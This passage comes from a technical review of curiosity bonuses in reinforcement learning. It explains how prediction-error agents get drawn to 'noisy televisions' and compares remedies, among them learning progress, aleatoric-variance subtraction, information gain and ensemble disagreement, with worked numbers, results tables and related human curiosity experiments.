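| Reachability, network trained alongside the agent | 40.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| Visits to new map squares | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 | 36.3 |

The reachability bonus beat the prediction-error bonus in every column. The last row helps show what went wrong with the other agents. The agent in that row gets its bonus from its true position on the map, so no television can attract it, but it still lost about a third of its score. This was probably because a quarter of its view was now useless, which would be a case of visual distraction.

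The better reachability agent also lost about a third of its performance when the static changed at every step, so there is no sign that the static attracted it. When the agent could change the picture itself, it lost 69% with static and 59% with the thirty pictures, so the television still seems to have attracted it somewhat.

The way the network learns may explain this, though Savinov and colleagues did not test the explanation. Static that changes at every step carries no information about how much time has passed, so the network can learn to ignore it. But when a picture changes only on demand, two observations that show the same picture are probably close together in time, and two that show different pictures may be far apart. A network that learns this pattern will overestimate the distance after a press, and the agent will earn a bonus for pressing.

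A clock on the wall would be worse. Observations an hour apart really are thousands of steps apart, and the clock would let the network detect the gap. An agent that stood still and watched the clock would keep getting a bonus for reaching "distant" observations, because the method measures distance in time steps, which pass even when the agent doesn't move.

The judgement also fails when the network is trained in surroundings unlike those where it is used. Savinov and colleagues trained it in a single room whose wall textures never changed, then used it in mazes with changing textures. The agent scored 0.8, compared with 24.7 with a network trained in the matching mazes and 8.6 with no bonus. With a network trained on thirty different environments, including the test mazes, it scored 19.3.

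Even a well-trained network predicts only whether two observations are near. Jiang and colleagues mapped its scores in a spiral maze and found that the scores identified close neighbours but hardly differed between moderately distant and very distant places. They instead trained a network to estimate distance and gave the agent a bonus based on the distance to the nearest observation in memory. This bonus kept working in the noisy grid puzzles where NovelD failed.

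### Later tests with televisions

Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, gave an agent a portable television in a 3D maze. One of the agent's four actions was to watch the TV, which filled its view with freshly drawn white noise. The agent scored 1 point for finding a red box. Agents given a novelty bonus by random network distillation did worse than agents with no bonus.

Their remedy was to reward the novelty of the prediction error itself. A small network learns to reproduce the errors that random network distillation makes, and the agent gets a bonus only when the network reproduces an error badly. In principle, errors on static become familiar as a type even though each frame is new. This raised the score by about 25%, to 0.9, but the agent with no bonus scored 0.85. That high score suggests that the maze needed little directed exploration, so the test is better at showing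 how much a bonus harms the agent than how much it helps. Noise still drew the largest bonuses of all the views they measured, though less so than before. Performance dropped when they replaced the small network with a count of how often each type of error had occurred, and they suggest this is because a count always treats white noise as new.

More recent evidence suggests that the harm can be modest. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a random network distillation bonus crossed a four-room maze in which one room added a random number to the agent's observation at every step. Its success rate was 90% without the noise and dropped by about 11% with it. The success rate of a second agent, which receives no bonus and always heads for a goal it knows in advance, dropped by about 8%. But the agent with the bonus spent two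 to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. In a small maze, an agent can waste that much time and still usually reach the goal.

The same researchers then removed the randomness and added a third dimension to the maze. The agent could move freely in it, although the start and the goal both lay at height zero. The agent with the bonus visited 65% of the enlarged space and the goal-seeking agent 40%, a difference of about 330 cells. The comparison is a little unfair, since only the goal-seeking agent could know that height didn't matter. Still, nothing in this maze was noisy or hard to predict, and the extra cells were new to the agent but irrelevant to its task.

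## Rewarding only errors that can be reduced

A novelty bonus shrinks with every visit, whether or not the agent is learning anything. To pay an agent only for learning, a designer needs to know how much of a prediction error further training could remove. That amount is the model's present error minus the error it would still make when fully trained:

$$b(s,a) = e(s,a \mid \theta_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[e(s,a \mid \theta_\infty)\big]$$

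Here $e$ is any measure of prediction error, $\theta_t$ is the current model, and $\theta_\infty$ is the same model after training has converged. The second term, averaged over everything that could follow action $a$ in state $s$, is the error that further training cannot reduce.

A model that expects a fair coin to land heads 90% of the time has an average surprise of 1.74 bits. The floor is 1 bit, so the agent earns 0.74 bits per toss at first and nothing once the model has learned the odds. The button with 256 equally likely pictures has a floor of 8 bits, so pressing it earns nothing once the model has learned those odds. A room the agent has never seen has a floor of zero because its layout never changes, so the first look still earns 8 bits. The ten rooms are now worth more than the button, where before they were worth at most a tenth as much.

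The floor depends on the model as well as the environment. If the button steps through its pictures in a fixed order and the model can store only half of that order, the surprise averages 3.5 bits per press forever, although nothing is random. Subtracting the floor removes this surprise too. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, count this as an advantage because the agent then spends its time on what its model can learn in practice. The drawback is that the agent also gives up on things that a larger model would learn. The definition also doesn't account for usefulness, so an agent watching a long film that its model could memorise earns a bonus until the model has memorised it.

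An agent cannot observe how much of its prediction error is irreducible, because it sees one outcome at a time and its model is still learning. Every method that rewards only reducible error therefore has to estimate the irreducible part or avoid needing to know it.

### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber's 1991 system rewards decreases in prediction error, so an error that cannot be reduced earns no reward. When an error can be reduced, the decreases over training add up to the starting error minus the final error, which is the reducible part.

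The system pairs the world model with a confidence module that learns how wrong the world model tends to be in each kind of situation. After every step, both train on what happened, and the agent's reward is the resulting drop in the confidence module's estimate of the error. Because that estimate draws on many past outcomes, a single lucky prediction changes it only a little.

Schmidhuber wanted the agent to avoid spending time on parts of the world that the model already predicts well or is unlikely to learn to predict better. He also wanted the reward to lead the agent to learn easy things before hard ones, which raw error cannot do because it does not measure how hard something is to learn. In a test world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The test included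 no other comparison, so it does not show how much the confidence module adds to a plain reward for errors.

### Why one observation is not enough

A simpler version does without the confidence module. The model predicts an outcome, trains on it, and then predicts the same outcome again. The bonus is the difference between the two errors:

$$b_t = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{t+1})$$

where $e_t(\theta)$ is the error that model $\theta$ makes on the outcome of step $t$. This bonus costs almost nothing to compute, but it can report progress where there is none. Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 at random, the model makes the best possible guess of 0.5, and each training step moves the guess a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. After a 1, the guess becomes 0.55 and the error on that 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.45. After a 0, the guess becomes 0.45 and the error again falls by 0.05. The agent earns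 0.05 at every visit, yet the model has become slightly worse, since its average squared error on the next outcome rises from 0.25 to 0.2525. Under this training rule, the bonus is always a tenth of the raw error, so it ranks situations exactly as raw error does. The false progress fades only if the training steps get smaller over time. Bhaskara and Wang assume that the expected improvement on pure noise is zero, which does not hold when the model is retested on the outcome it has just trained on.

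Comparing the errors from two separate visits avoids this bias but makes the result depend partly on chance. Suppose the screen shows a random digit from 0 to 9 and the model guesses 4.5. Its squared error is 20.25 if a 9 comes up and 0.25 if a 4 does, so a 9 followed by a 4 looks like an improvement of 20. These differences average out to zero, but the agent would need about a hundred pairs of visits before the typical error in its average was as small as a real improvement of 1.

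*In-context* learners are models that learn from a growing record of examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) argues that their prediction errors cannot supply this bonus in general environments, because the bonus requires retesting the model on transitions it has already seen.

### Subtracting a predicted variance

A model can also estimate how much its outcomes scatter. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, gave the world model two outputs for each pixel, an expected value $\hat\mu$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$. They call the result an aleatoric mapping agent, and its bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance:

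$$b_t = \sum_j \Big[(s_{t+1,j} - \hat\mu_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2\Big]$$

where $j$ runs over the pixels and $\eta$ sets how much of the variance to subtract. On the screen that turns all black or all white at random, the squared error is 1,764, and the variances of 0.25 on each of the 7,056 pixels add up to the same number, so with $\eta = 1$ the bonus is zero.

No one gives the model the right variance. It learns one by minimising, for each pixel,

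$$\frac{(s-\hat\mu)^2}{\hat\sigma^2} + \lambda \log \hat\sigma^2$$

A larger predicted variance shrinks the first term of the loss but raises the second. If the squared error averages $E$, the loss is lowest at $\hat\sigma^2 = E/\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the predicted variance settles at the average squared error.

The loss does not separate errors by cause. If the model keeps making errors because it has not finished learning, the predicted variance can grow to match those errors too, and the bonus then disappears where the model could still learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the subtraction removes exactly the irreducible error, and that the variance estimates may become unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent needs them most.

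Their tests show that the benefit depends on tuning. In MiniGrid, a set of small worlds made of rooms and doors, they turned an otherwise useless action into a television that filled about half of the agent's view with random values. With the television, an agent rewarded for raw error visited far fewer states, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. That result used $\lambda = 0.1$, at which the agent found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it in one set of runs. At $\lambda = 1$, the value at which the predicted variance should match the noise exactly, it found 85 without the television and 5 with it. Setting $\lambda = 0.1$ favours a variance ten times as large as the error, and the researchers had to stop the bonus from going below zero.

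In the video game Mario, agents trained on the bonus alone, and the television showed random photographs. With $\eta = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the agent got 616 units into the level without the television and 715 with it. With $\lambda = 10$, it got 1,092 units without and 451 with. The subtraction then removes only about a fifth of the error on noise, so the agent behaves much like one rewarded for raw error and goes further when there is no noise to attract it. Protecting against noise can therefore reduce exploration in environments without noise. Random network distillation and curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features also beat the aleatoric mapping agent in Mario and Space Invaders without the television, but did much worse with it.

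The researchers also found a natural equivalent of the noisy television in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives through a maze robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and returns. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. Subtracting a predicted variance from the same kind of bonus stopped this behavior. The version that predicted raw pixels learned that the police never chase a car that robs no banks, which let it explore without being chased. Its five runs varied widely, though. The agent explored well or extremely well in four of them and gave up exploring in the fifth.

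### Predicting the previous model's error

Hou and colleagues return to improvement but measure it against an average. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, the world model trains in rounds. Let $\varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}$ be the logarithm of the mean squared error that the model makes, after round $\tau$, on the observation arriving at step $t$. A second network, $g$, learns from stored errors to predict how badly the model from the previous round did in the same kind of situation. The bonus is the difference:

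$$b_t = g^{(\tau)}(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}$$

When the agent watches static, both versions of the model make the same average error, so positive and negative bonuses cancel out. Where the model is learning, its new error is lower than $g$ predicts, and the agent earns a bonus. The method records each error before the model trains on the observation, which avoids the false progress of the random pixel. Because the method uses logarithms, the bonus measures proportional improvement. Halving an error from 4 to 2 earns a bonus of about 0.69, and so does halving it from 0.04 to 0.02.

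Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, which is the change in the agent's beliefs about how the world works. They also prove that, under an extra condition, the two are zero together. These results are weaker than their description of the bonus as rising and falling with information gain, because a larger bonus could still accompany a smaller gain. The proof also averages over possible models, whereas the algorithm averages over recent errors, so support for the method has to come mostly from the experiments.

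The first experiment used pairs of handwritten digit images and no agent. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The new bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping bonus took about 400 steps and was higher for the random pairs until then, so an agent would have preferred them. The temporal-distance bonus of Jiang and colleagues stayed higher for the random pairs throughout.

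The second experiment put agents in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. Over ten runs, Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places of any method when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle brought up a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, the temporal-distance bonus led with 1,276. Learning Progress Monitoring's reported average over all three conditions was 1,348, which implies about 1,269 without noise, practically level with the leader. It therefore covered more of the maze with the noisy wall than without it, which is a reason not to read much into differences of this size.

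The picture is less favourable in Mountain Car, where the researchers counted how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table gives averages and spreads over five runs:

| Bonus | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
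| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble of models | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 | 33.1 |
| Temporal distance | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 | 34.9 |
| EME, a learned distance between successive states | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 | 63.6 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 | 38.5 |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 | 60.0 |
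| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 | 85.9 |

Noise reduced Learning Progress Monitoring's score the least, but the method came fifth of seven without noise. With noise, its six-point lead over the ensemble was well within the spread of its own runs, but its lead over inverse-dynamics curiosity was far too large to be chance. Inverse-dynamics features do not filter out this noise because the agent switches it on, as with the remote-controlled television. Hou and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves, and a method as sensitive to its settings as aleatoric mapping can easily score worse when others run it.

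In Atari games where choosing to do nothing could bring up a random photograph, Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of six comparisons. This noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and left it practically unchanged in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, the best method on Space Invaders without noise, fell to zero with it. In Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation. Its bonus decayed as the agent ran out of things to learn, then jumped when the agent entered a new region. In a small grid world with deadly lava, Learning Progress Monitoring only matched inverse-dynamics curiosity.

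### Learning the floor itself

Bhaskara and Wang start from a broader reward, the fall in the model's error on everything the agent has seen so far. This would also account for forgetting, because training the model on one transition can worsen its prediction of another. But to compute this reward, the agent would have to retest the model on its whole history at every step.

Most of that work cancels out. Suppose the error on one transition is 5 when the agent meets it, and later training brings it to 3, then 2, then 1. The falls are 2, 1 and 1, and their sum is just the first error minus the last, $5-1=4$. Without discounting, the same cancellation works for every transition, so the total reward over training is the same as if each step had paid

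$$b_t = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{\text{end}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{end}}$ is the model at the end of training. Replacing that model with a fully converged one, and its error on one outcome with the average over outcomes, gives the definition at the start of this section. The earlier bonuses then differ only in what they put in place of the floor. Zero gives the 1990 reward for raw error, and the error after one training step gives one-step improvement.

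Their agent, Curiosity-Critic, learns the floor with a small network called the critic, $\phi$:

1. The world model predicts the next observation, and the agent records the error.
2. The world model trains on the observation.
3. The updated model predicts the same observation again, and the critic trains to output this second error, given only the state and action.
4. The bonus is the first error minus the critic's output, $b_t = e_t(\theta_t) - \phi(s_t,a_t)$, or zero if that is negative.

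The critic's task is easier than the world model's, because the critic learns only how hard an observation is to predict, not what it will be. Its mistakes also tend to correct themselves. If it sets the floor too low for a noisy place, the bonus there stays high, so the agent keeps returning and each visit gives the critic another training example.

However, the critic trains on the current model's errors, which approach the final errors only as the model converges. This hardly matters for static, because the model's error is close to its minimum almost from the beginning. But when something is learnable and not yet learned, the critic overestimates the final error, so the bonus understates how much is left to learn.

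Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half, 450 cells always show the same picture, and neighbouring cells show shifted copies of each other's pictures. In the other 450, every visit brings up a new random picture. The best guess for a random pixel is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on all 200 pixels, so the floor there is $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and moves one cell at a time for 35,000 steps. The score is the model's final error on the learnable cells, averaged over five runs, so lower is better:

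| Bonus | Final error on learnable cells | Share of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on the pictures | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic stored as a lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
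| Critic as a neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Oracle given the true floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The 7.11 for the agent rewarded for raw error is close to the noise floor only by coincidence. That agent stayed among the random pictures and learned almost nothing about the fixed ones, and guessing 0.5 for every pixel of a fixed picture also gives an error of 7.07.

One-step improvement did far better than raw error, but worse on average than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this shortfall to the luck in single observations. The false progress of the random pixel may matter as much, because a perfect guess of 0.5 makes the same total error on every random picture, so luck can have little effect. Random movement also does unusually well here because there are no walls and the learnable half begins next to the starting cell. Bhaskara and Wang expect it to do much worse in a maze.

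The critic's lead over the best earlier method is small but consistent. All five of its runs ended with a lower error than any run of random network distillation on the position. It also brought the error below 3 sooner, after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for random network distillation and 34,400 for one-step improvement. The lookup table ended with almost the same error as the neural critic but took 25,300 steps to get below 3, because it had to learn each cell's floor separately. The network could generalise across cells, which is easy in this grid because the column number alone determines whether a cell is noisy.

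The visit counts show that the final error depends on more than where the agent spent its time. That agent spent more of its late steps in the learnable half than the randomly moving agent did, yet its error was more than twice as high. Bhaskara and Wang blame the time it spent among the random pictures, but this does not fit the visit counts. The order of visits may be a cause, because the model trains only on the current cell and may forget earlier ones, but they did not test this. They have not yet tried the critic on anything larger than the grid, so its performance with camera images is unknown.

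### Learning progress in people

Experiments suggest that learning progress also guides human curiosity, though not on its own. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and Mars, participants moved freely between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. They were more likely to stay where they were making more progress, and they chose where to go next partly by how much progress they expected and partly by how new the place looked.

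*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) included a task that nobody could learn. Online, 382 participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked and were immediately told whether they were right. The monsters came in four families. In the first, one visible feature determined the answer, and in the second, one feature determined it and another was irrelevant. The third required combining two features, and in the fourth the answer was random. After 15 required guesses per family, participants made 250 more with whichever families they liked. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test and let the other 186 choose as they wished. Pay did not depend on performance.

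Those preparing for the test gave the random family 36.9% of their choices, well above the 25% expected by chance. Those without a goal gave it 23.4%. To find out what drove the choices, the researchers modelled the appeal of each family as a weighted sum:

$$U = w_{PC} \cdot PC + w_{LP} \cdot LP$$

$PC$ is the share of correct answers in the last 15 guesses with that family, and $LP$ is the change in that share between the earlier and later part of those guesses. The model with both terms fitted better than the models with only one of them for 71% of the participants with a goal and 74% of those without one.

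Some participants mostly followed the first term, with a negative weight, so they sought out whatever they got wrong most often, much like an agent rewarded for raw error. After about 80 choices, they increasingly chose the random family. Others mostly followed learning progress, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the error-seekers. The researchers grouped people by the choices they had made, so this association does not prove that progress-seeking caused mastery or the reverse.

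Researchers disagree about how to measure learning progress. If progress means a falling error, a rising error pushes the learner away from the task. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a learner should instead explore more when a task changes or when it starts to forget. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory choices rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task, then gradually fell back. They propose rewarding the size of the change in error, whether the error rises or falls.

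That remedy can make the television rewarding again. With the random digit, the difference between the squared errors of two visits averages zero, but its absolute value averages 8, almost as much as the raw error (8.25). The agent has to average the changes before taking the absolute value. In 1991, Schmidhuber described a design that does this. A network learns the expected change in the world model's output, and the agent's reward is the absolute value of that expectation, so changes in opposite directions cancel before the reward is computed.

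In the image-network experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues, participants did not behave like learners who follow progress. They kept going back to the random images, whereas an ideal learner would have worked out how the images behaved and lost interest. Poor learning does not seem to explain this. When participants were asked afterwards to draw a map, at least three-quarters got each link on the route to the prize right, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route correctly. Searching for the other prizes was also practically futile, though participants did not know this, because the researchers had set the chance of reaching them at about one in a hundred million per attempt.

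Modirshanechi and colleagues group learning progress with information gain because both fade as the model improves. The poorer fit of information-seeking in their experiment is therefore also evidence against learning progress. Their novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual choices in the last round, compared with 33% for guessing. However, it has about 30 adjustable parameters, and they present it as a summary of the behaviour that may not match the mental process behind it.

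The two experiments also gave people different tasks. In the monster game, people had to learn rather than find something, and feedback after every guess helped them tell whether they were improving. In the image network, each unfamiliar picture might have led to a better prize. Novelty also best explained people's choices in an earlier search experiment, after which Xu and colleagues suggested that seeking uncertainty might make more sense if participants had to draw the most accurate map they could instead of finding a prize.

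## Rewarding information about how the world works

An agent rewarded for learning progress has to act first and then check whether its model improved. An agent with explicit beliefs about its environment can calculate beforehand how much it expects an action to teach it. Suppose it has several hypotheses $w$ about how the environment works and gives each a probability $p(w)$. When it takes action $a$ and sees observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns these into new probabilities, $p(w \mid o,a)$. The information gain of the action is the KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones, averaged over the observations the agent thinks could follow:

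$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(w \mid o,a)\,\|\,p(w)\big)\big]$$

An action earns nothing if no possible observation would change the agent's beliefs. The same quantity has a second form, which shows what happens to noise:

$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = \underbrace{H(o \mid a)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(o \mid a, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}}$$

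If the agent knows that a coin is fair, both terms are 1 bit and the information gain is zero. Now suppose the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The agent expects heads 75% of the time, so its total uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Knowing the type of coin would leave 1 bit of uncertainty if it is fair and none if it is two-headed, or 0.5 bits on average. The information gain from the toss is the difference, 0.31 bits. Once a tail comes up, the agent knows that the coin is fair, and further tosses have no information gain.

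The button with 256 pictures takes longer to exhaust if the agent doesn't know the odds. Suppose it starts out regarding every possible set of odds as equally likely. The first press carries 8 bits of surprise but only 0.61 bits of information. After $n$ presses, the agent knows each picture's odds to within a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. One more press narrows that margin by a factor of $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$, which is worth about $1/(2n \ln 2)$ bits. There are 255 odds to learn, since the last one follows from the others, so for large $n$

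$$\mathrm{IG} \approx \frac{255}{2n\ln 2} \approx \frac{184}{n} \text{ bits per press.}$$

After 25,600 presses, another press gives 0.007 bits of information, while the surprise is still 8 bits. But the agent would leave at once, because with a discount factor of 0.99, the first ten presses are worth less than 6 bits in total and a first look at a room ten steps away is worth about 7.

The result depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. On the screen whose 7,056 pixels each turn black or white at random, an agent that assumes the pixels are independent has 7,056 probabilities to learn, and its information gain falls as about $5{,}090/n$. An agent that instead treats every possible picture as a separate outcome with its own unknown probability gains 0.61 bits per press practically forever, because it never sees more than a tiny share of the possible pictures. This second agent still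 prefers unseen rooms, but once it runs out of them it can settle in front of the static, because by its own beliefs it is still learning.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, studied an agent whose only goal is to gather as much information about the world as possible. Its hypotheses can include every environment a computer program could generate, random ones among them, and it initially treats simpler programs as more probable. They showed that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. It does not count noise as information, and it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

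Earlier knowledge-seeking agents lack this resistance to noise. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare three designs, which differ only in their reward for a new observation $e$. All three predict it by averaging over hypotheses, $\xi(e) = \sum_w p(w)\,w(e)$, where $w(e)$ is the probability that hypothesis $w$ gives to $e$:

- The Shannon agent's reward is $-\log \xi(e)$, which is surprise.
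- The Square agent's reward is $-\xi(e)$, so it also seeks improbable observations.
- The KL agent's reward is information gain, the fall in the entropy of its beliefs.

In a deterministic world, the difference matters little. Each hypothesis assigns an observation a probability of 0 or 1, so an observation with $\xi = 0.3$ refutes hypotheses that together held 70% of the agent's belief. In a random world, an observation can be improbable under every hypothesis and refute none of them. Aslanides and colleagues say the Shannon and Square agents are prone to getting "hooked on noise".

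They ran the three agents in a 10 by 10 maze with one dispenser, which paid out at random 75% of the time. When the agents knew everything except the dispenser's location, finding it left them with nothing more to learn, and its payouts were the only unpredictable thing in the maze. The Shannon and Square agents stayed beside it. The KL agent wandered at random and so explored slightly more. When the layout was also unknown, the KL agent explored considerably more than the others. In one run, it came across the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. (The dispenser was also the source of task reward, so here the agents stuck on noise were in the best place to score.)

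Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, analysed how hard the idealised Shannon and KL agents are to compute when every computable environment is a hypothesis. Even for a finite lifetime, they could guarantee a near-optimal policy only from a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually gets it right, with no indication of when it has. They derived the same bounds for both designs, so the bounds are no evidence that resisting noise makes the ideal agent harder to compute.

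### Disagreement between models

A neural network has far too many possible settings of its weights for an agent to keep a probability for each. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used a small committee of networks instead. Five networks start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random resample of the agent's experience to predict features of the next observation. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

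$$b_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big\|f_i(o_t,a_t) - \bar f(o_t,a_t)\big\|^2$$

where $k$ is the number of networks and $\bar f$ is their average prediction.

On the screen that turns all black or all white, training moves every network's guess towards mid-grey. Each grey guess still has an error of 1,764 whenever the screen changes, but five identical guesses have zero variance, so the agent gets no reward. The networks have not been trained on rooms that the agent has never entered, so their guesses there differ.

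The bonus measures the spread of the networks' guesses, not of their errors. This matters because networks can disagree and still have equal errors. If the true value of a pixel is 0.5, for example, guesses of 0 and 1 are as far apart as possible but equally wrong. When Pathak and colleagues rewarded the variance of the errors instead, the agent did significantly worse on Atari games.

They tested the method against three kinds of noise:

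- In pairs of handwritten digits, some with a predictable second digit and some with a random one, disagreement fell almost to zero for both kinds, while prediction error stayed higher for the random pairs.
- In the Unity maze, the method matched a prediction-error bonus without the television and beat it when the agent could change channels.
- In Atari games that sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, it outperformed earlier methods, though it started slightly slower in Pong.

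Because the formula does not contain the actual next observation, an agent can compute the bonus before it acts. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a robot arm directly on the gradient of the bonus, without reinforcement learning. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for prediction-error curiosity. These results are evidence of faster learning but not of resistance to noise. The two trained robots also used different learning algorithms as well as different bonuses.

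Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, extended the idea with an agent called Plan2Explore. An ordinary curiosity bonus sends an agent back to places that surprised it, which may no longer be surprising when it returns. Plan2Explore instead imagines sequences of actions inside a world model, and five small networks predict the next image's features at each imagined step. The agent trains its policy to reach situations where the networks' predictions will disagree, then goes there and adds the new data to its training set.

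Sekar and colleagues derive the bonus from information gain. If every network assumes noise of the same fixed width, the aleatoric term is the same for every action, so maximising information gain means maximising total uncertainty, which is greatest when the networks' predictions lie far apart. On 20 control tasks with camera images, the agent explored without task rewards before learning what the task was. It almost matched Dreamer, which had received task rewards throughout. However, the tasks contain nothing like a noisy television, so this result also doesn't show whether the method can handle such noise.

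### When disagreement stays high on noise

Pathak and colleagues say the networks will agree on noise "given enough samples", but the number needed can be large. A network trained on $n$ resampled frames of the black-and-white screen learns roughly their average. This average varies between resamples, so the total disagreement is about $1{,}764/n$, which is still 17.6 after 100 frames. Hou and colleagues complain more generally that agents given uncertainty-based bonuses eventually escape a noisy television but waste many samples first.

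Information gain also falls as $1/n$, but it does not grow with the size of the noise. Suppose one pixel has bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and another of 0.05, and the agent knows both standard deviations. After 100 visits to each, one more look at either pixel gives about 0.007 bits of information. The disagreement is 0.0025 for the first pixel and 0.000025 for the second, so an agent rewarded for disagreement would have to visit the noisier pixel 100 times as often before the two bonuses were equal. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that when noise differs between states, total predictive variance can make a noisy region look uncertain even if the model is confident about the dynamics there.

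Sekar and colleagues argue that their measure still applies when the noise varies, since it then captures information about the average outcome. But suppose an agent doesn't know whether a screen stays mid-grey or flickers between black and white. All five networks predict an average of mid-grey either way, so the agent gets no reward for looking, although one look would settle the question. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) avoids this problem by comparing the whole distributions that the networks predict. Its bonus, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This equals the information gain of an agent whose only hypotheses are the networks. With five networks, it cannot exceed $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits.

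Networks may also fail to agree because the noise is part of their input. When Le and colleagues let an agent switch on a television with endless white noise, a disagreement bonus, one of their baselines, did no better than no bonus. A likely reason is that none of the networks has trained on any new frame of static, so their predictions of what follows it can differ each time. Networks large enough to memorise individual frames, instead of averaging over them, could also keep disagreeing, because each would have memorised a different sample.

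### Counting only what a plan has not yet revealed

Disagreement scores every step of a plan separately. An agent planning to walk down an unexplored corridor gets full credit for all fifteen steps, even if the first look would settle what the rest contain. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, developed a bonus called Conditional Information Gain to correct this. It starts from a standard identity:

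$$\mathrm{IG}(\text{plan}) = I(w; s_1) + I(w; s_2 \mid s_1) + \cdots + I(w; s_T \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{T-1})$$

The left side is the information about the world that a plan of $T$ steps would add to the agent's stored experience. Each term on the right is the information that one step adds to the steps before it.

To estimate these terms, the method takes each network's deviation from the average prediction at every step of the plan. Let $K_{jt}$ be the product of a network's deviations at steps $j$ and $t$ (a dot product), averaged over the networks. Then $K_{tt}$ is the ordinary disagreement at step $t$. $K_{jt}$ is large when the same networks deviate in the same direction at both steps, which suggests that settling one question would settle the other. The bonus is

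$$r_t = \log\Big(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}^\top \tilde K^{-1}\mathbf{k}\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2 d$ is an estimate of the noise across the $d$ entries of the latent state, $\mathbf{k}$ lists the values of $K_{jt}$ for the earlier steps, and $\tilde K$ is the matrix of $K$ between those earlier steps with $\sigma^2 d$ added along its diagonal.

For example, suppose the disagreement is 4 at every step and the noise term is 1. The first step earns $\ln 5 = 1.61$. If the second step raises an unrelated question, it also earns 1.61. If it raises the same question again, the formula subtracts $4^2/5 = 3.2$ and the step earns $\ln 1.8 = 0.59$. A third step on the same question earns 0.37.

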